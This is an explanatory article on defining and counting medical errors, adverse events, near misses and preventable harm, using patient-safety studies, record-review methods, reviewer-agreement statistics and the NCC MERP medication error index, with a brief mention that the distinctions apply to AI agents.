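# Errors, adverse events and preventable harm: what to count when experts and AI agents make mistakes

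## What has to be decided before mistakes can be counted

A count of mistakes in expert work can measure errors, adverse events or preventable harm. An error is a fault in planning or carrying out the work, whether or not it hurts anyone. An adverse event is harm that the work itself causes, which can happen without an error. Preventable harm is harm that better work would have avoided. Researchers have separated these most carefully in the field of patient safety. Much of that field's method goes back to the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a review of American hospital records from 1984. The same distinctions matter for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks through a series of actions with software tools.

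Anyone counting mistakes must first establish what kind of event to count, what to divide the count by, who judges the doubtful cases, and how well those judges agree.

### One dose in four versions

In an invented case, a small child has a severe infection and needs 20 mg of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The case can unfold in four ways.

- *The caught overdose.* The doctor slips a decimal place and orders 200 mg. The hospital pharmacist notices and rings the ward, and the child gets 20 mg.
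- *The harmless overdose.* The doctor orders 200 mg, nobody notices, and a nurse gives it. The child goes home well.
- *The harmful overdose.* The doctor orders 200 mg, a nurse gives it, and the drug damages the child's kidneys.
- *The harmful correct dose.* The doctor orders 20 mg, the right amount for the child's weight. The nurse gives exactly that, the staff do all the usual blood tests, and the drug damages the kidneys anyway.

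Two yes-or-no questions sort these stories into a table.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | Caught overdose, harmless overdose | Harmful overdose |
| **No error** | Ordinary treatment: 20 mg, and the child recovers | Harmful correct dose |

People could count different parts of this table and all publish the result as a "mistake rate". Someone who counts errors takes the whole top row and finds three among the four stories. Someone who counts injuries from treatment takes the right-hand column and finds two. Someone who counts only injuries that an error caused finds one.

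Published definitions put the caught overdose in the top row. PSNet, the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives a similar example with the blood thinner heparin. Its *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) counts a wrong dose on the order as a medication error even if a pharmacist detects it before anything leaves the pharmacy.

Real tenfold errors spread across the table in much the same way. In *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, Tse and Tuthill (2021) collected reports from paediatricians and hospital pharmacists of every case they met in two years in which a child's dose was at least ten times the correct one or at most a tenth of it. There were 50 cases. In 30 the child never received the drug, and in 20 the child received some or all of the wrong dose. Five children were harmed, one of whom needed intensive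 care, and all five recovered. So the figure for Wales is 50 if we count all errors, 20 if we count those that reached a child, and 5 if we count those that caused harm. None of these figures includes harm from correct doses, because the survey collected only errors. Such totals depend heavily on interception. At the children's hospital that Doherty and Donnell (2012) studied in *Tenfold medication errors*, pharmacists caught nearly half of more than 250 tenfold errors over five years.

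### Three judgements behind every count

Placing a case in the table takes two judgements, whether somebody did something wrong and whether somebody came to harm. The table doesn't record whether the error caused the harm. Suppose the child gets 200 mg and her kidneys fail, but the infection was bad enough to have caused that by itself. The case belongs in the top right-hand cell because there was both an error and harm, but the overdose may not have harmed her.

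These judgements require different evidence. Identifying an error requires some idea of what a competent doctor would have done. Identifying harm requires examining the patient and deciding how slight an injury still counts. Identifying a cause requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) reprints two cases from the Harvard study that show why error and harm from care have to be judged separately. In the first, a patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries of the heart. The reviewers thought the examination had probably caused the stroke, but they found that the patient needed it and that the doctors did it properly, so this was harm from care without an error. In the second, a doctor examined only part of the bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing and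 reassured him. Twenty-two months later he turned out to have colon cancer that had spread to the liver. The reviewers faulted the care because a proper investigation might have found the tumour while it was still curable. Their judgement about cause therefore rests on a guess about how far the cancer had progressed nearly two years earlier.

In practice, people let their answer to one question influence their answer to another. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a 44-item checklist for reporting such research, that even experienced clinicians sometimes confuse error with harm, and that knowing how a case ended biases judgements of the work. The harmless and the harmful overdose involve the same slip, but a reviewer who has just read about the damaged kidneys is likely to judge it more harshly.

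### Why the client usually cannot tell

Asking the person who received a service does not always reveal whether a mistake was made. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot be sure of its quality even after using it. *Credence goods and fraudulent experts* (Emons, 1997) gives examples. New brake shoes work just as well if the mechanic replaced the old ones too early, and a patient who lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who lost a diseased one. Conversely, a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

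A client learns little about the quality of work from its result, because good work sometimes turns out badly and bad work often turns out well. In Emons's model, a product in good shape is more likely to work than one in bad shape, but neither is certain to work or certain to fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 drivers have their cars serviced and mechanics neglect 100 of the cars. Within the year, 45 of the 900 cars in good order break down (5%), as do 20 of the neglected ones (20%). A driver whose car has broken down therefore has a 20 in 65 chance, about 31%, of having had a negligent mechanic. About five of those 20 neglected cars would have broken down even after a proper service. The owners of the other 80 neglected cars have no breakdown that year and don't suspect the neglect.

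The child's parents are in the same position. They may never hear of the caught overdose or the harmless one. After the harmful overdose, they see that her kidneys are failing but may blame the infection. They may well suspect a mistake if the correct dose harms her, even though nobody made one.

One way to identify mistakes is to give experts a case whose right answer is already known, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe in *Credence goods in the literature*. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The experimenters could recognise the wrong advice only because they had determined the right advice beforehand. With ordinary clients, somebody has to determine the right advice afterwards.

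### Unit of count and denominator

The *unit of count* is the kind of event being counted, which may be errors, near misses (errors that could have caused harm but did not), adverse events or preventable adverse events. The *denominator* is the quantity the count is divided by. In hospitals it may be drug orders, admissions, patients, deaths or patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). For AI agents it may be runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at one task).

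The same errors can be reported with different denominators, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Tse and Tuthill express errors in Wales both as one per 3,797 admissions and as 4.6 per 100,000 children a year. Gutierrez‐Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2026), in *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement*, compared three hospitals. The private one had the most adverse events per 1,000 patient-days (103) but the fewest per 100 admissions (48). Both figures are right, because its patients had adverse events at a faster rate but stayed for less time. Dividing adverse events per admission by adverse events per patient-day gives an average stay of under five days there, against about seven and nine days at the two public hospitals.

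Researchers also have to decide what counts as a single event. A hospital-acquired infection that leads to septic shock and then death is one event or three, depending on the rule. Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to state which rule they used, and whether a rate gives the number of events or the share of patients with at least one. In the Mexican hospitals, more than a quarter of the affected patients had two or more adverse events, so the two figures differ considerably.

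### How record review works

Clients cannot supply these judgements, so researchers mostly get them from *record review*, in which experts read case records after the fact and decide whether an event occurred, what caused it and, in many studies, whether it was preventable. Griffey and colleagues call it the gold standard for research on adverse events and medical error. It is also widely used. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review, covers studies of 552,623 records from 932 hospitals.

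It would take too long for senior doctors to read every record, so the work usually has two stages. In the first, a nurse screens each record against a list of warning signs. The Harvard study's method has 18 signs, and the other common method, the Global Trigger Tool, has 53. *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals*, which drew on the work of 66 nurses and 55 physicians, lists the 18. They include an unplanned return to the operating room, an infection caught in hospital, an adverse drug reaction, an unexpected death, a complaint in the notes and, at the end, any other undesirable outcome.

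If a record has at least one sign, it goes on to the second stage, where physicians decide whether the patient came to harm and then rate how likely it is that care, rather than the illness, was responsible. The usual scale runs from 1 (virtually no evidence that care was the cause) to 6 (virtually certain evidence). *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* describes a procedure in which a score of 4 or more, meaning better than even odds, makes the case an adverse event, and physicians rate preventability on a similar scale with the same cut-off. This cut-off is a convention that not every study follows. Of the six studies in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* that used the six-point scale, four required a score of at least 4 and two accepted a 2, which means slight evidence.

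The list of 18 consists almost entirely of signs of a bad outcome. A nurse using it would send the harmful overdose and the harmful correct dose to the second-stage physicians. She would probably find nothing to mark in the other two stories, although both contain a tenfold error, and the physicians never see the records she sets aside. They also depend on what the staff wrote down. In the Mexican study, where one physician did both stages, a case was recorded as having no adverse event if the notes did not document any harm, even when the outcome strongly suggested one.

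### How far reviewers agree

If two competent reviewers reach different verdicts on the same record, the count depends on who reviews it. Researchers therefore have two reviewers judge the same sample of records and measure *reviewer agreement*, which is how much more often their verdicts match than they would by chance.

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) studied a committee of specialists at a Dutch university hospital who had already judged the records of patients who died there. The committee judged 50 of those records again without access to its earlier verdicts.

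| | Second round: no adverse event | Second round: adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| **First round: no adverse event** | 19 | 6 |
| **First round: adverse event** | 3 | 22 |

The verdicts match in 19 + 22 = 41 of 50 records, or 82%. But some of that would happen if the committee had been guessing. It found an adverse event in 50% of the records the first time and in 56% the second time. Two unrelated sets of answers with those proportions would both be "yes" in 0.50 × 0.56 = 28% of records and both "no" in 0.50 × 0.44 = 22%, so they would match half the time. The statistic called *Cohen's kappa* is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

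kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Here the committee's agreement was 64% of the way from chance to perfect. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think of disagreement. The two rounds disagreed on 18% of records, about a third of the 50% expected by chance.

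The correction for chance matters most when the event is rare. Imagine two reviewers who each flag 5 records out of 100, and never the same ones. They agree on 90 records, all of them "no", so their raw agreement is 90%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so their kappa is slightly below zero. Real studies show a milder form of this. In the Mexican hospitals, a nurse re-read 35 records and agreed with the physician on 30, or 86%, which is higher than the Dutch committee's 82%. But the kappa was 0.59, lower than the Dutch committee's, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of the records.

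This form of kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. For graded scores, such as the six-point scale of causation, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the cases. A value of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variation comes from those differences and the rest from differences between reviewers and plain inconsistency. Vanbelle and colleagues note that the two measures are very close for yes-or-no verdicts on more than about 20 cases. Both can be low even when reviewers rarely differ, if the cases are so alike that there is little real variation to detect.

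Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, since two of them can overlook the same injury. When they disagree, someone has to choose a rule for the final count, such as asking a third reviewer or discussing the case until everyone agrees. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* cites an earlier finding that estimated rates depend heavily on how much consensus and confidence are required. In the Dutch table, for example, the committee found an adverse event in 22 of the 50 records on both occasions and in 31 on at least one, so the rate is 44% if both readings must find an event and 62% if one is enough.

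## Errors: faults in the work, whether or not anyone is harmed

Two reviewers checking the same record for errors need a shared definition of error. The one medical writers use most often goes back to the psychologist James Reason. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), a report for the US Institute of Medicine, adopted a version of it that covers both execution and planning. An error of execution is a planned action that does not go as intended, and an error of planning is the use of "a wrong plan to achieve an aim".

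### Plans, actions and rules

A doctor who means to order 20 mg of gentamicin but writes 200 mg makes an error of execution. Reason calls this a slip because other people can observe it, and uses the word lapse for a failure of memory, which they can't. If the doctor instead misreads a child's weight and intends to order 200 mg, the order matches the intention but the plan is wrong, and Reason calls this a mistake. The two orders look identical on the chart, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by finding out what the doctor intended. Kohn and colleagues warn against treating slips as minor, since patients can die from them.

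Reason defines an error slightly differently from the Institute, as a planned sequence of activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, he says that a pedestrian struck by falling space debris has made no error, and that a golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green has not played correctly. His definition doesn't settle whether the harmless overdose was an error, because the doctor achieved the intended outcome if that was the child's recovery, but not if it was a dose of 20 mg. The Institute's wording avoids this ambiguity for slips, because it depends only on whether the action went as planned.

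Kohn and colleagues write that a wrong plan cannot achieve the desired outcome, but patients sometimes recover on the wrong antibiotic because some infections clear up by themselves. The patient's recovery or death is therefore a poor guide to whether the plan was wrong, and somebody still has to say what makes a plan wrong.

People can also err by doing the wrong thing or by failing to do the right thing. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009), which sets out standard terms drafted for the World Health Organization, illustrates this with a bowel cancer screening programme that begins with a test for hidden blood in the stool. A doctor who goes straight to a colonoscopy without the stool test commits an error of commission, and one who never arranges the stool test commits an error of omission. Runciman and colleagues allow both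 kinds in planning and in execution. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* lists them only under execution, so it has no obvious place for a doctor who never thought of the test.

Runciman and colleagues use a separate term, *violation*, for a deliberate deviation from an operating procedure, standard or rule. They note that violations are rarely malicious and can become routine. A nurse who forgets the second check on a dose has had a lapse, but one who skips it because the ward is busy and everyone skips it has committed a violation. Both leave the same unsigned box on the chart, so anyone who counts errors from charts will probably count some violations too.

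### A word with 25 definitions

Most people who write about medical error don't keep to Reason's definition. Runciman and colleagues cite one survey that found 17 definitions of error and 14 of adverse event, and cite another review as finding 24 definitions of error. That review, *What do family physicians consider an error?* (Elder, Pallerla and Regan, 2006), gives the number as 25.

Some of this variety arises because people use "error" to mean different things. Elder and colleagues report that the safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods described three uses of the word in *Mistaking error* (2004): the cause of a failure, the failure itself, and a departure from a standard process. In the harmful overdose, the cause is the misplaced decimal point, the failure is the injury to the child, and the departure might be a dose check that the pharmacy skipped. Even the harmful correct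 dose could count as an error if the word means the failure itself, since the treatment damaged the child's kidneys. If it means the cause of a failure, the caught overdose doesn't count, because nothing failed in the end.

The definitions that Elder and colleagues collected also differ over harm. One covers any deviation in a process of care, whether or not it could hurt the patient. Another covers acts and omissions that peers would have judged wrong at the time, if they had potentially negative consequences. A definition from an Australian study of adverse events covers only acts and omissions that caused an injury or contributed to one. In a 2004 American opinion survey, pollsters told respondents that medical errors are mistakes that result in serious harm. Of the four stories about the child, only the harmful overdose would count as an error under the last two definitions.

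PSNet takes a middle position in its current introduction, which a university team wrote with US government funding and last reviewed in 2024. The body text defines an error as an act or omission that leads to an undesirable outcome or has "significant potential" for one, while the summary defines it as one that exposes patients to a potentially hazardous situation. Both definitions cover the caught overdose, because 200 mg could have hurt the child. They don't clearly cover a doctor typing the wrong room number in a note that nobody will use, although this is a planned action that did not go as intended.

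Hofer, Kerr and Hayward (2000), in *What is an error?*, argue that efforts to reduce errors should be proportional to their effect on outcomes and to the cost of preventing them. A hospital that gave equal attention to every wrong room number would have less time for overdoses. This is a reasonable case for tying the word "error" to harm, but it concerns which errors deserve attention, and a hospital can act on it by grading errors after counting them. If harm is part of the definition, nobody can identify an error without first estimating what it did or might have done, and one of two identical slips can count as an error only because the patient was more fragile.

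### Diagnosis: wrong in hindsight or wrong at the time

The right diagnosis often becomes clear only after the doctor has had to act. Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt (2024) point out in *Framing diagnostic error* that "error" can therefore mean either that the diagnosis was wrong or that it fell short of what a doctor could reasonably have achieved with the information available at that stage of the disease.

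Zwaan and Singh (2015) compare the main definitions in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*. Mark Graber and colleagues call a diagnosis an error if it was missed, wrong (the doctor made another diagnosis before the correct one), or unintentionally delayed when sufficient information was available earlier. They judge all three from the more definitive information that eventually emerges. Hardeep Singh counts only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the evidence available, regardless of harm.

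Zwaan and Singh give an example that the two definitions can classify differently. A patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C sees a doctor, who diagnoses influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C, and another doctor takes a chest X-ray and finds pneumonia. Perhaps the pneumonia developed in those two days, or perhaps the first doctor could have heard it through a stethoscope and didn't. The later X-ray can't show which, and the first doctor may not have recorded how the chest sounded.

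The table applies the definitions to four invented versions of that first visit. It adds the US National Academies' definition, which also covers a failure to communicate the diagnosis to the patient.

| What happened at the first visit | Graber | Singh | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has pneumonia, but no examination could have revealed it yet. The doctor diagnoses influenza. | Error | No error | Depends on what "timely" means |
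| The doctor doesn't examine the chest, misses audible signs of pneumonia and diagnoses influenza. | Error | Error | Error |
| The doctor doesn't examine the chest and diagnoses influenza, which happens to be right. | No error | No error | No error |
| The doctor correctly diagnoses pneumonia, but nobody tells the patient. | No error | No error | Error |

The doctor in the third row was as careless as the one in the second, but none of these definitions counts the visit as an error. They require something to be wrong with the diagnosis or with how the patient learned of it, even if the patient wasn't harmed. A reviewer using the Institute of Medicine's definition could still call the skipped examination a wrong plan or an unfinished one.

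Singh's definition comes closest to judging the doctor's work, but it is harder to apply because reviewers have to reconstruct what the doctor could have known. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes one instrument for doing so, the Revised Safer Dx. Reviewers rate their agreement with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The first 12 ratings concern particular parts of the diagnostic process and don't add up to a score. They prepare the reviewer for the last statement, where the reviewer still has to judge whether there was an error. Zwaan and Singh suggest that researchers should report such judgements on a scale, because a yes or no hides the doubtful cases.

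Khan and colleagues conclude that no single definition has become universal. Published figures therefore vary widely. Hunter and colleagues estimate that there are between 40,000 and 4 million diagnostic errors a year in the United States, depending on the definition. They also cite an estimate of 7 million patients a year in emergency departments alone, which is above their own range.

A count of diagnostic errors can also be lopsided if it includes only missed diseases, the kind of error most people think of. A doctor could miss fewer diseases by testing everybody for everything. Zwaan and Singh give the example of coeliac disease, which doctors often miss in patients with chronic diarrhoea. More testing would find more cases, but it would also produce false positives in people who have an irritable bowel. Telling those people they have coeliac disease is a diagnostic error too.

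### What family doctors call an error

To learn how practising doctors use the word "error", Elder and colleagues wrote five short scenarios about medical tests and sent them to 1,000 randomly chosen members of the American Academy of Family Physicians and 25 family physicians known for their work on medical error. They asked whether "an error or mistake" had occurred and deliberately left both words undefined. They received usable answers from 284 members and 23 experts.

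| Scenario | Members who saw an error | Experts who saw an error |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes "normal, file" beside a clearly abnormal thyroid result. | 100% | 100% |
| A doctor orders liver tests, gets a report on blood fats instead and passes it as normal. The patient turns out to have hepatitis A. | 87% | 100% |
| A patient has high blood sugar. The nurse phones once, gets no answer, and the patient returns eight months later with a much higher reading. | 87% | 96% |
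| A patient comes in to discuss a head scan, and nobody can find the results. | 62% | 74% |
| An assistant drops a tube of blood, and the patient has to come back for another sample. | 47% | 57% |

The researchers judged that all five scenarios met the Institute of Medicine's definition of error. Yet half of the members said the broken tube was not an error, and several called it an accident. About one in seven couldn't decide whether the missing scan was an error.

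Elder and colleagues suggest that doctors first notice that something went wrong and then consider whether it did harm, whether such things happen often, and whether one person was responsible. In the thyroid case, the patient had continuing symptoms, the mistake was uncommon, and one person was obviously responsible. The broken tube injured no one, and such breakages probably happen in every practice that draws blood. The explanation is plausible, but five scenarios can't test it, because they differ in several of these respects at once. Fewer than 29% of the members replied, and the researchers did not design the survey for statistical comparisons. The survey does show that if a hospital or clinic asks its doctors to report "errors" without further instructions, each doctor will report only what he or she considers an error.

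### The same care with a different outcome

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether the severity of harm by itself changes how reviewers judge care. They took 21 real cases, covering eight kinds of complication, in which patients had suffered temporary or permanent injuries connected with anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except for a plausible outcome of the opposite severity. They divided the cases at random into two sets, so that each reviewer saw only one version of any case, and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists who didn't know the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

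Ratings were significantly harsher for the worse outcome in 15 of the 21 pairs. When the researchers changed a temporary injury into a permanent one, the proportion of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury into a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. Because the shift was similar in both directions, it is hard to attribute the result to something odd in the invented endings.

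Some of the effect could be sensible inference, because an anaesthetist who reads in a short case summary that a patient was permanently injured might suspect that the care was worse than the summary mentioned. But the anaesthetists were asked about the care described, and the researchers had made up the outcome in half of the versions, so in those versions the outcome was not evidence about the care.

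The experiment is a limited guide to counting errors because every patient in it was injured, so it compares serious harm with slight harm, not with no harm. Six of the pairs also showed no significant effect. Still, Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, describe the same pattern as one of the most reproduced findings in research on accidents. In the typical experiment, two groups judge identical behaviour, and the group told of a bad outcome finds more fault with it, even when warned beforehand that knowing the outcome may influence them.

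Knowing the outcome may also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a talk by Cheney on how well pairs of reviewers agreed about the care in malpractice claims. They agreed only slightly when the injury was temporary, but their agreement was fair to good when it was permanent. The better agreement could have come from a shared tendency to condemn the care when the outcome was terrible.

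A warning is therefore a weak remedy. Researchers can do more by withholding the outcome, for example by giving reviewers the record only up to the decision. This is hard to do in the usual two-stage review, where nurses select records largely because something went badly.

### Hard cases

Zwaan and Singh describe a case that a panel of 21 experts discussed at a conference in 2013. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a blocked bowel but, after discussing it with her, tried a constipation medicine first to spare her the radiation, injected dye and cost of a scan. The doctor told her to return if it didn't work. She came back the next day, and a scan showed that a hernia was blocking her bowel, so she needed surgery.

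Most of the panel thought the answer depended on how likely the hernia had been at the first visit. If her symptoms suggested a hernia, the doctor should have ordered the scan then, because a blocked hernia needs rapid treatment. If constipation was much more likely, waiting could have been good practice. If an error is a fault in the work, her operation doesn't change either answer, because a sound decision can still have a bad result.

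However, according to *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, De Ville and Novick also count "flawed state-of-the-art errors", decisions that prove mistaken although nobody could have made better ones with the knowledge available. They do this to separate error from blame, which is useful because an exhausted nurse can make an error without deserving punishment. But their category would make every unlucky choice an error, including the correct dose that caused harm, if the drug's danger had been unknown at the time.

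Definitions of error differ on whether a justified departure from a guideline counts. Suppose the ward's protocol sets the gentamicin dose by weight alone, and the doctor orders less because a blood test shows that the child's kidneys are already weak. This is an error in one of the senses that Cook and Woods list, because it departs from a standard process. Under the wording of Runciman and colleagues, it is a violation, because the doctor deliberately deviated from a standard. They add that violations increase risk, but here the lower dose protects the child. Under the Institute's definition there is no error, because the plan was right and the doctor carried it out.

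If the blood test belonged to another child, the verdict changes, because the doctor has not only broken the protocol on purpose but also made a wrong plan. An auditor who only compares orders with the protocol would record the same deviation in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know the doctor's reason for departing from the protocol and the facts behind it.

People correct some slips within seconds. The doctor types 200, notices the mistake, deletes a zero and signs an order for 20 mg. The keystroke went wrong but the order went as intended, so whether the planned action failed depends on which of the two counts as the action. Elder and colleagues cite research by Tamuz and others in which hospital staff regarded errors they had detected and corrected as non-events, a natural part of the work. Woods and Cook give a reason to take such corrections seriously. They regard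 detecting trouble and recovering from it as a large part of how people keep dangerous work safe.

If a count included every corrected keystroke, most of the errors in it would be typing slips. World Health Organization guidelines, quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, warn that asking for reports of all errors may bring in an overwhelming number. A workable rule is to choose a point at which the work is finished, such as signing the order, and count only the faults that remain then. By this rule the caught overdose is an error, because the pharmacist found it after the doctor had signed, but the zero deleted before signing is not. The choice of point is a convention, and researchers who choose different points will get different totals from the same ward.

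### One error or ten

Deciding how many errors occurred is as uncertain as deciding what counts as an error. In the survey scenario with the missing liver tests, somebody supplied the wrong report and the doctor failed to notice. That makes at least two faults, although Elder and colleagues asked only whether an error had occurred.

Kohn and colleagues discuss a heart operation for which a newly hired nurse had set up three infusion pumps. The anaesthetist arrived late and only glanced at them. During the operation one pump let a drug flow freely into the patient, who received an overdose but recovered. They call the free flow the *active error*, a fault at the front line with almost immediate effects. They also list five *latent* failures, which are weaknesses further back in the organisation, including how operations were scheduled and how new staff were trained. The same overdose could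 count as one error or six. The hospital never found out whether someone had set up the pump wrongly or the pump had malfunctioned, so "active error" here describes what went wrong, which may not have been a person's mistake.

Classification can also inflate the number of events. Runciman and colleagues would file an overdose from a wrongly set pump under both medication and equipment, so adding up the categories would count it twice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, by contrast, counts one or more missed opportunities to reach the right diagnosis as a single "diagnostic safety event", as Khan and colleagues describe.

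Repetition causes the largest differences. Two hypothetical wards each give 1,000 doses in a month. On ward A, a doctor works out a child's dose from the wrong weight and orders ten doses, and the nurses give all ten as ordered. On ward B, nurses make five unrelated slips, each affecting one dose.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong doses | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong doses per 1,000 | 10 | 5 |

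Ward B has five times as many faults as ward A, but ward A has twice as many wrong doses. Under the Institute's definition, ward A made one error of planning, followed by ten actions that went as intended. Counting this as one error is better for measuring how often people go wrong, because one correction would have put all ten doses right. The number of wrong doses better measures how much the patient was exposed to, so it is also worth recording next to the error.

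Even the count of one assumes that nobody else had a duty to notice the doctor's mistake. If ward A requires a nurse to recalculate the dose each time, and the nurses skipped this on all ten occasions, their ten omissions plus the doctor's mistake make eleven errors. A ward that requires more checks can therefore record more errors from the same wrong plan.

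## Near misses and errors that do no harm

A ward that requires more checks will catch more of its errors before they can hurt a patient. Most people would call an intercepted error, such as the caught overdose, a near miss. They also use the term for an error that reaches the patient but does no harm, like the harmless overdose, and for a dangerous situation in which nobody has made an error yet, such as a cupboard with two strengths of gentamicin side by side in almost identical vials.

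### Chance or recovery

Published definitions differ on which of these cases to include. PSNet defines a near miss as an event or situation that caused no injury "only because of chance". *Patient safety in elderly hip fracture patients* (Merten, Lubberding and colleagues, 2011) requires a "planned or unplanned recovery", meaning that somebody or something stopped the harmful act before it was complete. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) includes acts and omissions that could have harmed the patient but did not, because of "chance, prevention, or mitigation".

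| | "Only because of chance" | "Planned or unplanned recovery" | "Chance, prevention, or mitigation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caught overdose** | No, if the pharmacist checks every order | Yes | Yes |
| **Harmless overdose** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Look-alike vials** | Yes | No | Only if storing them that way counts as an act |

The number of near misses depends on the definition. The Welsh survey of tenfold errors contains 30 if the term requires a recovery, 15 if the drug must reach the child and, by luck, do no harm, and 45 if either is enough. If two hospitals each used one of the first two definitions, they could publish near-miss counts from the same records with no cases in common.

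PSNet then departs from its own wording, saying that a near miss involves an error and that the patient may escape harm through early detection as well as luck. In its example, a nurse brings a man's pills to his roommate, who notices the mistake and refuses them. *Incident Reporting*, an earlier chapter by Wald and Shojania for the same US agency, reserves "near miss" for errors that somebody caught. It uses "no harm event" for a case in which a patient with a known penicillin allergy receives a similar antibiotic and happens not to react.

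Some papers extend the term "near miss" to events that harmed the patient. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* includes events that staff intercepted before they caused permanent injury, which might include a case where a patient could hardly breathe for two days and then recovered. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* classes a near miss as a type of adverse event, even though it defines adverse events as injuries.

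The least confusing usage is to apply "near miss" to any error that could have caused harm but didn't, to record whether the error reached the patient, and to call the look-alike vials a hazard. A "no-harm event" is then an error that reached the patient and did no detectable harm, whether or not it could have caused harm.

### The medication error index, from A to I

A standard scale for drug errors has separate categories for most of these cases. The scale, from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022), sorts errors into nine categories by what happened to the patient. The examples in the table are invented.

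| Category | Meaning | Example with a correct dose of 20 mg |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Circumstances that could cause an error | Two strengths of gentamicin stand side by side in similar vials. |
| **B** | An error that does not reach the patient | The doctor orders 200 mg and the pharmacist stops it. |
| **C** | An error that reaches the patient without harm | The nurse gives 22 mg. The child is well and needs no extra care. |
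| **D** | An error after which the patient needs monitoring to confirm that there is no harm, or treatment to prevent it | The nurse gives 200 mg. Extra blood tests show that the child's kidneys are healthy. |
| **E** | Temporary harm that requires intervention | The 200 mg impairs her kidneys. Doctors change her treatment, and she goes home on the planned day. |
| **F** | Temporary harm that leads to a hospital stay or a longer one | Her kidneys recover, but she stays an extra week. |
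| **G** | Permanent harm | Her kidneys never fully recover. |
| **H** | An error after which the patient needs life support | The overdose paralyses her breathing muscles, a rare effect of gentamicin, and she needs a ventilator for a day. |
| **I** | Death | She dies, and the overdose may have contributed. |

The Council labels category A "no error", B to D "error, no harm", E to H "error, harm" and I "error, death". The correct dose that caused harm fits none of these categories, because it involved no error.

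The order of the letters does not always match the severity of the harm. A child who needs a ventilator for a day and recovers completely ranks above one with lasting kidney damage. The boundary between C and D can also depend on whether anyone noticed the error. In the original story of the harmless overdose, nobody noticed, so nobody ordered extra tests, and a reviewer might choose C. If a nurse had spotted the mistake an hour later and the child had been given extra tests, the same overdose would be a D.

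For most of the harm categories, an error counts as harmful if it *may* have contributed to the harm. The overdose therefore counts even if a severe infection could have caused the child's kidney failure by itself. This test of cause is looser than the usual one in record review, which requires a probability above 50%.

Omissions are also hard to classify. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, a study of emergency care for children before they reach hospital, equates near misses with categories A and B. One of its examples of a near miss is a crew that fails to record a child's vital signs. But according to NCC MERP, an error of omission reaches the patient, which would put this failure in category C or higher.

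People can nevertheless apply the scale fairly consistently to written cases. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports a study in which 101 participants, recruited through a US error-reporting system, each classified 27 scenarios. Kappa was 0.61 with all nine categories and 0.74 with the categories merged into six. A flow chart or computer program to guide participants' choices made no difference. Agreement on real records would probably be lower, because reviewers have to search the notes for the facts that a scenario provides.

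The categories describe what happened, so they do not show how dangerous an intercepted error was. Intercepted orders for 22 mg and 200 mg are both category B. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* therefore recommends a second score for how serious the consequences could have been if nobody had caught the error.

### Where hospitals catch drug errors

Researchers who study drugs call a near miss a *potential adverse drug event*, meaning an error that could have injured the patient but did not, either because it was caught or by luck. The University of Southern California's medication manual (USC, 2012) uses the term similarly, for a drug safety problem, such as an excessive daily dose, that did no harm. The term is narrower than "medication error" because many medication errors were unlikely to hurt anyone.

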